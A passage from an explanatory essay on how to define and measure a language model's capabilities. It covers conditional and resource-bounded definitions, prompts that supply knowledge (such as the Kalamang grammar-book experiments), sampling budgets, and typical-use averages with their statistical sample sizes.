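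Discarding outputs can hide a weakness. If the 60 missing sums were all the ones that involve carrying, the 95% would be no evidence about carrying. Harding and Sharadin warn against making broad claims when a model attempts only a narrow range of queries, and suggest that testers may then need to examine its internal states. If testers find no set of conditions that works, the protocol has them conclude that the model lacks the ability, even though conditions they didn't try might have worked.

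Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to explain why prompting methods help. They suggest that solved examples help partly by getting a model to attempt the right task, and that writing out the steps makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

### Objections

We can't always tell from a model's behaviour what it is attempting. If two procedures give the same answers to every possible question, changing the question can't show which one the model is using. This hardly matters for addition, and Harding and Sharadin accept that it would be fair to say somebody who had memorised every Ming vase in existence could detect forgeries. It matters more for claims that a model understands language rather than tracking which words occur together. Harding and Sharadin reply that their behavioural test is only one way to apply the definition, that the best explanation may depend on what happens inside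 the model, and that testers should admit how much they don't know.

Some tasks, such as translation, allow no harmless rewording. Changing a word in the source sentence usually changes the correct translation. A tester can reword the instruction instead, but a sentence has many good translations, so a competent model might fail the test by choosing a different one. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test is too coarse for translation and for very specific abilities, and they again treat it as replaceable. For those tasks, testers need other evidence that the model is attempting the task.

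Another objection concerns a model that never attempts hate speech, whatever the prompt, because of its safety training. The existential definition implies that the model has lost the ability, but on the conditional analysis it still has the ability if it would succeed whenever it tried. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that "if it tried, it would succeed" has a definite truth value for such a model. In case it does, they offer an amendment from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues (2017), which requires that some action leading to success be practically available.

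Under the amendment, how available an action is to a language model is measured by the total probability of all the texts that would count as doing it. If training reduced this to zero under all conditions, the ability would be gone. But when a program samples tokens in proportion to their probability, almost any text has a tiny chance of appearing. The amendment therefore needs a minimum probability, which somebody has to choose, as with the success threshold.

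### Prompts that contain a method

Harding and Sharadin hope that their condition will exclude prompts from which a model merely repeats information. It excludes the instruction to output 57, but not the list of 10,000 sums. With the list in the prompt, a model can respond to a change from 23 to 24 by reading a different line and answering 58, and rewording the question makes no difference. The tester has to change the list to find out whether the model is adding or looking up the answer. For example, if the list gives 61 as the sum of 24 and 34 and the model answers 61, it is using the list.

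*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses a similar step to measure models that process images as well as text. It scores a model on a task three times: with no help, with correct answers to the prerequisite tasks in the prompt, and with wrong ones. It calls the score with correct help "intrinsic" capability, because that score is meant to isolate the step under test. Supplying information is therefore a reasonable way to test a model's ability to use it, provided the tester names that ability in the claim.

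A prompt can also contain a method that works on questions its writer never considered. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions include moving along a tape, writing a digit, and jumping to another instruction if the current digit is 1. The transformer runs the program by writing out each step as text.

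Such a prompt can't be a list of answers, because the prompt is finite and there can be infinitely many questions. The transformer can't have memorised every function either. Yet its weights contain no more about addition than a computer with no programs installed. If prompts and running time are unlimited, its capabilities under the existential definition include every computable task. The conditional analysis doesn't exclude any of these tasks, because a program that adds, for example, responds to the numbers in the right way. Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, so they didn't prove that trained models have the same power.

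Trained models can follow some methods supplied in a prompt. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) describe work in which a model that could add learned to multiply from a prompt that explained in exhaustive detail how to multiply using additions. They argue that it is unclear whether such a prompt reveals an ability or creates one, and that testers who ignore the difference may overestimate what a model can do.

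### Learning Kalamang from a book

The best-known case of this problem is the translation of Kalamang, a Papuan language unlikely to have been in language models' training data. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues put material from a Kalamang grammar book into models' prompts and asked for translations. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores for translation from English into Kalamang on chrF, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters it shares with a correct one. The best model result in the original study was 45.8, and a human linguist who worked from the same kind of material scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the entire book in its prompt, later scored 59.1.

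These scores don't show which part of the book helped. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, divided the book into its translated examples and its explanations of grammar, then gave each part to the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored 100 test sentences with chrF++, a version that also takes word order into account:

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
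|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few relevant translated sentences for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |

*Speaking of Language* (2026), a survey, describes scores between 25 and 55 for translation into English as "almost usable". Adding the explanations to the examples raised the score by 3.6 points in one direction of translation and lowered it by 0.3 in the other. Aycock and colleagues found that the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt predicted the scores well, and concluded that the explanations made no significant difference. On their own, the explanations doubled the score that Gemini got with no material, but they also contain Kalamang words, which may account for the gain.

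The short prompts with relevant sentences produced better translations into Kalamang than the book did, though they averaged about 800 tokens and the book about 100,000. A small translation model fine-tuned on the book's sentences scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

Results for other languages are mostly similar. Shaw and colleagues tested Kanuri, an African language with about 9.7 million speakers and little digital text, and found that translated sentences helped most and that a grammar alone wasn't enough. But models do use grammar in some settings. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) reports that performance in Tulu, which also has little training data, fell by 47 percentage points when the supplied grammar was deliberately wrong. This is the same kind of check as printing a wrong sum in the list, and it shows that the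 models were following the supplied rules.

*Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating from Xibe and Chintang, languages spoken in China and Nepal. Each prompt contained the relevant grammar rules, either as a plain list or as a step-by-step analysis of the sentence. The analysis helped most models, and it raised one model's Chintang translation score by 23 points on a 100-point scale, as judged by another model. But the team built these analyses from expert annotations of each sentence's structure. When they trained models to write the analyses themselves, the models learned the format but often got the content wrong. Part of the gain therefore came from linguists' work on the test sentences.

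### The model or the model with the book

Under the orthodox analysis, the book is a background condition, so a model that translates well enough with it can translate Kalamang. The conditional analysis gives the same result, because the translations depend on the sentences in the right way. The capability set might then also include translating many languages that nobody has tried, since Shaw and colleagues note that 1,904 languages have a detailed grammar of at least 300 pages. Most people would say that the linguist in Tanzer's test could translate Kalamang with the book, but not that the linguist knew Kalamang.

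A further experiment separates what the book contributes from what the weights contribute. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to translate other languages with dictionary entries, sample sentences and grammar passages in the prompt. They rewarded translations with a high chrF score and used no Kalamang in training. These are the model's scores from English into Kalamang:

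| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Without Kalamang material in the prompt | 14.7 | 16.9 |
| With Kalamang material in the prompt | 25.6 | 34.6 |

One Kalamang test sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." The trained model translated it as "Rustam sees and hears the sound" without the material and as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold" with it.

Training mostly improved how well the model used the material, so the weights hold a general skill of translating from reference works, while the prompt supplies the knowledge of Kalamang. Saying that the model can translate Kalamang is misleading without adding "with a dictionary and sample sentences". A test of what criminals could do with a model should include any textbook they could paste into the prompt, but a test of what the model knows should not.

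Anwar and colleagues suggest that game theory might help to divide the credit between a model and the things around it. One candidate is the Shapley value, which averages how much each part adds over every order of adding the parts. In Aycock and colleagues' tests of translation from English into Kalamang, Gemini scored 11.0 alone and 29.1 with a word list. A simple program that looked up each word in a dictionary, with no language model, scored 18.9. If the dictionary and the word list are equivalent, Gemini raises the score by 11.0 when added first and 10.2 when added second, so its share is 10.6 and the list's is 18.5. This calculation assumes that scores can be added, which is doubtful, and Anwar and colleagues regard the choice of method as an open problem.

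### Looking inside the network

If a prompt can supply part of the answer, one response is to define a capability by what happens inside the model. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, split each input into a part that identifies the task and a part that contains the data. On their definition, a model has a capability if, for every input in a stated range, a linear readout of one of its layers (a weighted sum of that layer's activations) gives the correct result, even if the model doesn't output it.

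The range matters because a system can have an ability on some inputs and lack it on others. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that handles numbers up to 255, computes 200 + 50 correctly but gives 44 for 200 + 100. Anwar and colleagues propose a similar definition based on behaviour, in which a claim about a capability names both the function and the inputs on which the model computes it.

Jain and colleagues used their definition to study what fine-tuning removes. They trained small models to count the letter a in a string, then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one. The tuned models no longer output the number of a's, but a linear readout could often still recover it. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the original behaviour.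 Jain and colleagues call the small added step a wrapper around the old ability.

They found something similar in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned one model to stop writing plot twists, until only 12% of its stories had one, the same share as for a second model that had never trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of training both models to write twists, 56% of the first model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the second's.

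Unlike the existential definition, this internal one counts an ability as present if a readout can find it, even if training has left no prompt that can elicit it. It is more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model's weights, because a little retraining may bring the ability back.

Jain and colleagues' definition doesn't settle the Kalamang case, though. Part of the prompt identifies the task, and the definition allows that part to be a grammar book. A tester still has to decide how much information that part may contain.

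Anwar and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which a model counts as able to add if any part of its network performs addition, even if that part is never active. They also describe an approach from psychology, in which researchers compare many models' scores on many questions and treat the hidden factors that best explain the differences as capabilities. These factors may not match any ability people have a name for.

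Definitions based on a network's internals can also be too permissive. To show that a network carries out a certain algorithm, researchers look for a map from the network's internal numbers to the algorithm's steps. They then check whether changing those numbers alters the output as it would if the network ran the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that any network can be matched to any algorithm in this way if there is no limit on how complex the map can be.

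Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on a task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". With a complex enough map, even language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the task perfectly. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but assumes that networks store information linearly, and the paper cites growing evidence that they don't always do so. A sufficiently complex map can supply what researchers credit to the network, just as a long enough prompt can, so an internal definition also needs a limit on what the tester may supply.

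## Limiting prompt length and computation

Under a resource-bounded definition, a model has a capability if some prompt of at most a stated length gets it to do the task with at most a stated amount of computation. The length limit excludes prompts full of answers, and the computation limit excludes success by endless guessing.

### An input bound and a work budget

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, worked this idea out mathematically. Sunehag treats a system as a program together with its state, which is everything stored in it before the task begins, such as a language model's weights. The system receives a task and possibly an extra input, such as an instruction, a hint or some data. The input bound is the greatest length the extra input may have, in bits. The work budget is the most computation the system may use, under a counting rule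 that the tester fixes beforehand. The formalism has two main quantities:

```
least work (λ)      =  the smallest amount of work that reaches the target
                       with some extra input of at most λ bits

shortest input (w)  =  the smallest λ for which the least work is at most w
```

Sunehag's example is a program that accepts exactly one string of zeros and ones, and a system that looks for this string by testing candidates in order. Suppose the string has 20 digits and comes last in the order. Each digit supplied in the extra input halves the search:

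| Digits supplied | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 |

With a budget of 1,000 tests, the shortest sufficient input is 11 bits. These numbers apply only to a system that searches blindly. A better system might work out the string by reading the checking program.

Under this definition, a system's capabilities are the targets it reaches within the input bound and work budget stated for each. A bound of 1,000 tokens excludes a prompt that lists the answers to 10,000 sums, but no sensible bound excludes a prompt that gives a single short answer, since the number 57 takes only six bits. The bound is therefore useful when one prompt has to serve many questions, or when the answer is much longer than the bound. Sunehag's measure of how much computation a target requires sets the bound at the length of the shortest program that produces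 an acceptable answer on a fixed reference computer, plus a small margin. For example, a table of the correct results for every chess position with only a few pieces is far too long to fit, but the rules that determine those results are short, so a system given only the rules has to compute the results itself. Nobody can compute this shortest length in general, so testers would have to choose a bound by judgment. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) raises the same difficulty.

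### Hints and abilities

Sunehag separates a hint from an ability by changing either the input or the system's state, one at a time. Assistance changes the input so that the same system, in the same state, reaches a target with less work or does better within the same budget. For example, a message that names the faulty function assists a model that has to repair a program. Learning changes the state. Earlier computation must have produced something that stays in the system and saves work under the same input bound, without anyone supplying it again.

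In the Kalamang experiment by Šnajdr and colleagues, the gain from putting dictionary entries and sample sentences in the prompt is assistance, and the further gain from training on other languages is learning.

Allowing long inputs can hide what a system has learned. A book of opening moves saves a chess engine work if the input contains only the position, but not if the input may also contain the best move. A test of what a model knows should therefore allow very little extra input. Length is also only a rough measure of how much a prompt helps, since short prompts with well-chosen sentences worked better than the whole Kalamang book.

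*The Value of a Prompt* scores a prompt by its effect instead. In the simplest form, a prompt scores b if it makes a particular answer 2ᵇ times as likely. A hint that raises the chance of the right answer from 1% to 64% scores 6, because 2⁶ is 64. The same hint scores at most 1 with a model that already gives the right answer half the time, because the chance can at most double. The score therefore depends on the model, whereas an input bound is the same for every system being compared.

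### Prompts that a scaffold writes

Harding and Sharadin didn't settle how complex a scaffold must be before it creates a new system. Sunehag lets the tester draw the boundary anywhere, provided that the tester keeps it fixed and counts input and work accordingly. Suppose a scaffold has to fix a bug. It uses 40,000 tokens to run tests and write a short summary that names the faulty function, and the model then uses 20,000 tokens to write the repair. There are two ways to do the accounts:

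| | Boundary around the model | Boundary around the scaffold and model |
|---|---|---|
| Input from outside | Bug report and summary | Bug report |
| Work | 20,000 tokens | 60,000 tokens |

If the boundary is drawn around the model alone, the summary is outside help and doesn't count against the budget. If it is drawn around the whole program, producing the summary is part of the system's work, and the budget has to cover it. Both accounts are correct. The first describes what the model can do when it is given the summary, and the second describes what the whole program can do without being given it.

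The wide boundary still leaves out some of the work. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a scaffold that never used GPT-5.4-mini, the scaffold's code became part of the system's state. Neither the input bound nor the work budget covers the work of writing that code. Sunehag counts that work separately, as part of producing a state that has the capability.

### Repeated attempts

Because of random sampling, Sunehag also defines a reliable work budget, the smallest budget at which some permitted input succeeds with a required probability. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The number of attempts needed to reach a probability α is therefore

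```
k  =  log(1 − α) / log(1 − p),  rounded up
```

At 1% per attempt, a 90% chance of success takes 230 attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 90% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.243% | 947 | 1,893 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 12.5% | 18 | 35 |
| 40% | 5 | 10 |

Sunehag uses the 10% and 40% rows to show that the existential definition can miss a large difference in sampling budget. If a prompt may dictate which tokens the model picks, both models can produce the right answer with the same amount of work, so a definition that accepts any prompt does not distinguish them. With ordinary sampling, the 10% model needs more than four times the budget of the 40% model.

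The 230 attempts are useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. Picking one at random gives a 1% chance of being right, the same as making a single attempt. A majority vote also fails unless the wrong answers are so varied that each appears less often than the right one. With a perfect checker, the search can stop at the first success, so it uses about 90 attempts on average, though the limit must still be 230.

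Extra attempts help less when the checker misses wrong answers. Sunehag imagines a model that has to repair a line of code so that it returns the larger of two numbers, each 0 or 1. The model gets it right half the time, and otherwise writes code that always returns the first number. A program draws two candidates and returns the first that passes its tests. If the tests cover all four pairs of inputs, the program returns a correct repair 75% of the time. If they cover only pairs of equal numbers, the wrong code also passes, so the program always returns its first candidate and its success rate stays at 50%.

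### Behaviours within reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, apply a similar idea to a dispute about what further training does to a model. A model has a tiny chance of producing almost any text, so they ask what it can produce in practice with finite sampling and search, which they call its accessible support.

Some behaviours lie in "basins", where ordinary sampling produces them reliably. Others lie in "tails", where a single attempt rarely succeeds but many attempts do, or behind "barriers", because they require a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Behaviours to which the model gives no probability are "unsupported". Li and Liu say this does not mean "impossible forever", since new data or a different architecture may bring them within reach. They stress that a behaviour's category depends on the model, the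 sampling method, the way of judging answers and the computing budget.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* sets numerical thresholds for two of these borders. A model counts as capable of solving a problem if its success rate is at least 12.5%, or an average of one right answer in eight attempts. At exactly that rate, the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts is only 66%. The model counts as incapable if its rate is below about 2.3%, the upper limit on the plausible rate after 128 attempts without a success. Between the two thresholds, the problem is in transition.

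These thresholds can hide partial ability. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem only 0.243% of the time, and 128 attempts would usually all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 16.8% of the time, which is above the 12.5% threshold. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the thresholds, trained several small models on single steps in artificial algebra systems and tested them on problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, its success rate rose above the threshold on 22.6% after training, and the average success rate on those was about 60%.

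They regard this as a new capability. Li and Liu test whether training only made an existing behaviour more common by checking whether the untrained model can produce it with a larger sampling budget. In the five-step example it can, since 1,000 attempts would have a 91% chance of including a right answer. The model lacks the capability at a budget of 128 attempts and has it at 1,000, so the dispute about whether training creates abilities is partly about which budget to use.

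Search can also change which behaviours can be elicited with limited computation. Repeating the whole five-step solution until it is correct takes about 410 attempts on average. If a scaffold can check each step and repeat only the ones that fail, it needs about 17 steps.

### The cost of finding a prompt

Sunehag's least work assumes that the system already has the best input within the bound, so it leaves out the computation used to find that input. The search is counted only if the boundary includes the search program. There are about 2.1 million strings of 20 bits or fewer, so a program that tries them all may need 2.1 million runs. Each further bit doubles the number, so nobody could complete such a search for prompts of ordinary length.

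How much of the computation used to find a prompt should count depends on how often people will use the prompt. Suppose a team uses 10,000 runs to find a prompt that raises a model's success rate from 1% to 64%. With a perfect checker, the model then needs an average of 1.6 attempts per question instead of 100, so the search saves runs overall after about 100 questions. For a single question, the team would need fewer runs on average if it skipped the search and kept guessing. If the team publishes the prompt, others can use it without repeating the search. A tester estimating what attackers can do should therefore count the search for the first attacker but not for later ones, which is a reason to report the computation used in the search separately from the computation needed to use the prompt.

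### Scores that rise with the budget

Once a claim includes a budget, testers can vary the budget and plot the results. Sunehag defines a system's grasp as the levels of performance it can reach at each budget, with the input bound fixed. One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system can reach every level the second can, using no more work. If one system does better on a small budget and the other on a large one, neither dominates, and the question of which is more capable has no single answer.

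McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured such curves at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The scaffold summarised old text when the history grew long, and a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the model got feedback on whether each answer was correct. A run counted as a success at a given budget if the model had submitted a correct answer within that budget.

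The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit beyond the one that published tests typically use:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical limit | Limit in this study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
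| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because the comparison starts from published tests, which already allow millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on these two benchmarks when the token budget rises from 1 million to 10 million.

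These curves count a run as successful if any submission was correct, which assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether its answers were right, and 8.3 points when it didn't.

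A model's score can vary even when the number of tokens is fixed, because a tester can use them in one long run or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, one run with 5 million tokens solved 42% of the questions. Splitting those tokens equally among ten runs raised this to 61%, counting a question as solved if any run got it right. On FrontierMath, splitting the tokens helped only once the total reached 9 or 10 million, because with fewer, each of the ten runs was too short.

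The effect was larger in AISI's tests of hacking skills. AISI estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate may be an extrapolation, because at the time of AISI's earlier published results, the longest task in the set took 12 hours. In a simulated attack on a network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

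AISI also compared how long a task takes a person with the fewest tokens any model needed to do it. A one-minute task needed thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week of work billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model may fail them because it ran out of tokens.

A larger budget doesn't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing from a much larger token budget on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench rose with spending, but that more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher on a test of defending against attacks. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A flaw in the test can also keep scores from rising, if the scaffold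 limits the number of turns or loses track of earlier work.

### Tokens, dollars and minutes

Sunehag describes tokens and money as practical stand-ins for work, and says that how they relate to the actual computation depends on how the system runs. A token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model, and a token count leaves out the work of any calculator or search engine the model uses.

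The unit used to limit computation can change which model looks best. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, limits each task by cost and by time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost much more per token than the other models, and more than half its runs ended early at the cost limit. It trailed at low limits, but its score rose from 11.0% to 19.2% when the limit went from $5 to $10 per task, and with a high enough limit it could achieve the best results. Price would have made no difference if every model had been given the same number of tokens.

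Each unit suits a different purpose. Dollars matter to a company choosing a model to use, and minutes matter to a defender who has to stop an attack in progress. Tokens are convenient for comparing runs of the same model because they don't depend on prices.

### Who sets the budget

The definition doesn't specify how large the budget should be. AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens in its published series on hacking skills so that results from different models would be comparable. It acknowledged that the limit held the models back. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI kept the limit because without it, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate the length of task they could handle. The budget kept the test informative, but AISI didn't choose it to match what an attacker would spend.

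The limit also affected the measured speed of progress. AISI had estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the length of tasks that models could handle doubled every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, because newer models made better use of the extra budget.

For safety tests, McFadyen and colleagues want results at both high and low budgets, because the first show what a well-funded group could do and the second show what is available to almost anyone. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether spending more still lets the model solve harder tasks. If scores are still rising with the budget when the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

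### When computation gets cheaper

A claim that a model can't do something within a given budget can become false when prices fall, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose each attempt at an attack costs $1, the model succeeds 1% of the time, and the attacker can recognise success. For $50, the attacker gets 50 attempts and about a 40% chance that at least one works. If the price falls to 10 cents, $50 buys 500 attempts and about a 99% chance. An earlier report that the model can't reliably carry out the attack for $50 would then be wrong. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on whether models could replace its researchers at competitive cost, so a model could also cross that threshold if it became cheaper to run.

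A claim stated in tokens or attempts stays true when prices change, since the model still has a 40% chance of succeeding in 50 attempts. But if the tester chose 50 attempts because that was all a criminal could afford, the claim stops being relevant once prices fall. A report that gives the success rate across the range of token budgets, along with the date and price, lets readers work out the result at new prices, up to the largest budget tested.

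## Defining capability by typical use

What a model can do within a budget still depends on the best prompt that fits the budget, which most users never find. Under a typical-use definition, a model has a capability if its average success is high enough over a stated mixture of queries and prompts, usually one meant to resemble what people send to the model.

### An average instead of a best case

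Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a definition of this kind in a paper about copying abilities from one model to another. With one label left out, their formula is:

```
E [ m(M; q, p) ]  ≥  τ        for random q from Q and random p from P
```

M is the model. Q is a distribution of queries, meaning all the queries that might come up and how likely each one is. P is the same for prompts, which are the instructions or solved examples that accompany a query. Together, q and p make up the model's input. The metric m scores the model's answer, for example 1 for a correct sum and 0 for a wrong one. E is the expected value, the average score over a very large number of random draws of q and p. The threshold is τ.

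The earlier example with three prompts shows the effect of P. The model scored 60% with prompt A, 60% with prompt B and 40% with prompt C. If half of all users write A, 40% write B and 10% write C, the average is 58%. If 80% write C and the rest write A or B, it is 44%. With a threshold of 50%, the model has the capability for the first group of users and lacks it for the second. Under the existential definition, the model has the capability in both cases, because it scores 60% with its best prompt.

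Balasubramanian and colleagues add two conditions in words. First, they call τ a baseline and require the average to be "significantly above" it. This matters for yes-or-no questions, where a coin flip scores 50%. Second, the result must hold under small changes in wording. Otherwise, a model that scored 100% with one phrasing and 20% with an equally natural one would pass with an average of 60%. They don't say how small the changes must be.

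Averaging also mostly solves the problem of prompts that supply the answer. If one user in 10,000 pastes the correct answer into the prompt, the average rises by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, so testers don't need to limit prompt length. Lucky prompts also matter little, because the average includes unlucky ones too.

A model that falls short of the threshold may still do better under unusual conditions. Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability latent if prompting or steering (changing the model's internal activations while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training. They recorded how step-by-step prompting shifted the activations of Qwen1.5-14B, then added a matching shift to the smaller Qwen1.5-7B. The smaller model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without any request for step-by-step reasoning.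 The distinction between latent and absent again depends on whether some prompt or steering method would work, and it is hard to prove that none would.

### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists have long distinguished what people can do at their best from what they usually do. Cronbach (1949), in *Essentials of psychological testing*, treated tests of ability separately from measures of typical response, such as questionnaires about interests and personality. A test of maximum performance asks people to do as well as they can, while a measure of typical performance is meant to capture their ordinary behaviour and is inaccurate if they make a special effort.

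Someone might type 80 words a minute in a one-minute test and average 50 over a working day. Which speed matters to an employer depends on whether they have an urgent document or are planning a year's work. The existential definition is like the one-minute test, with the tester's search for a good prompt in place of the typist's effort.

A typist's average depends mostly on the typist, but a language model's average under this definition also depends on how other people write prompts. Harding and Sharadin objected to HELM on these grounds, but a typical-use definition includes this dependence deliberately, since its claims are about a model as used by a particular population.

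### What random samples can establish

A tester can settle a claim about an average by drawing queries and prompts at random from Q and P, running the model once on each pair, and averaging the scores. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard inequality gives a sufficient number of runs:

```
n  =  ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)
```

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance that the estimate falls outside it. The tester needs about 2,050 runs to be within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to be within 1 point.

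The number of runs the formula requires doesn't depend on how many queries are possible, so 2,050 runs are enough for the 8.1 billion five-digit sums and for all the questions a bank's customers might ask. It doesn't depend on the model either, as Wu and colleagues emphasise in their paper on certifying capabilities. Their proof that tests can't count a model's errors exactly relied on mistakes hidden in a tiny part of the inputs, and mistakes that rare barely change an average.

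Under this definition, failures also count as evidence. If a model gets 70% of the 2,050 runs right and the threshold is 80%, the tester can conclude that the model lacks the capability, because its true average is very unlikely to be above 73%. No untried prompt could overturn this conclusion, since it already covers all the prompts in P in their stated proportions. Only a model whose true average is very close to the threshold remains hard to classify.

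As in the earlier calculations, the draws have to be independent, so 100 wordings of each of 20 questions don't count as 2,000 runs.

### Several settings at once

One company's staff may use a model mostly for billing questions, while another's may use it mostly for technical ones. Wu and colleagues studied how many tests it takes to estimate a model's average performance in several such settings at once. They found that the number depends on how well a single test can cover all the settings.

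Suppose 80% of queries in the first setting are about billing and 20% are technical, and the second setting has the opposite mixture. The tester draws one set of queries, half billing and half technical, and uses it for both estimates. For the first setting, the tester gives each billing result a weight of 1.6, which is 80% divided by 50%, and each technical result a weight of 0.4. For the second setting, the tester swaps the weights. If the model is right on 90% of billing queries and 50% of technical ones, the weighted averages are 82% and 58%, the same as the averages in the two settings.

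Large weights make an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted results can dominate it. The chi-squared divergence measures this cost. For a setting with distribution p and a test with distribution q, it is

```
χ²(p‖q)  =  Σ p(z)² / q(z)  −  1
```

where the sum runs over all the queries z. In the example it is 0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 − 1, or 0.36, for both settings. The chi-squared radius V is what remains after the tester has chosen q as well as possible. It is the smallest value that the largest of these divergences can have. Wu and colleagues proved that the following number of samples is enough to estimate the averages in all m settings at once:

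```
n  =  C × (1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²
```

C is a fixed constant. The table gives V for four cases:

| Settings | V | Cost factor, 1 + V |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 |
| Two settings, with mixtures of 80/20 and 20/80 | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| Each setting uses a different half of the same kinds of query | 1 | 2 |
| m settings with no query in common | m − 1 | m |

In the third case, there are 20 kinds of query and 184,756 ways to choose ten of them, and each choice could be a setting. A test with equal numbers of all 20 kinds covers every one of these settings. This multiplies the number of samples needed by 2, and the logarithm in the formula also grows by a factor of about five if δ is 5%. By this formula, testing all 184,756 settings takes only about ten times as many samples as testing one.

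This is possible because the settings overlap, and the last row shows the case where they don't. Suppose the test gives setting i a share sᵢ of its queries, in the same proportions as they have in that setting. Every query from setting i then has a weight of 1/sᵢ, and the divergence is 1/sᵢ − 1. A larger share for one setting means a smaller share for another, so the tester does best by giving each setting a share of 1/m. Every divergence is then m − 1, so V is also m − 1, and the number of queries the test needs grows in proportion to the number of settings.

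Wu and colleagues proved that when settings are unrelated, no method can do much better than testing each one separately, even a method that chooses each question based on earlier answers. In their proof, a separate coin toss decides whether the model's success rate in each setting is slightly above or slightly below 50%, so results from one setting reveal nothing about another. With 50 unrelated settings, a margin of 3 points and 95% confidence in all 50 estimates together, the earlier inequality gives about 4,200 runs per setting, or 211,000 altogether. The difficulty remains even if the tester wants to know only the model's score in its worst setting.

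Their evidence that V sets the cost in general is a little weaker, because the matching lower bound assumes that no setting concentrates on queries the test almost never includes. They don't know whether this assumption is necessary.

To calculate the weights, the tester has to know how likely each query is in each setting, and nobody knows this for questions in English. Sorting queries into types such as billing and technical avoids the problem only if queries of each type are about as hard in one setting as in the other.

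### Wording as a source of error

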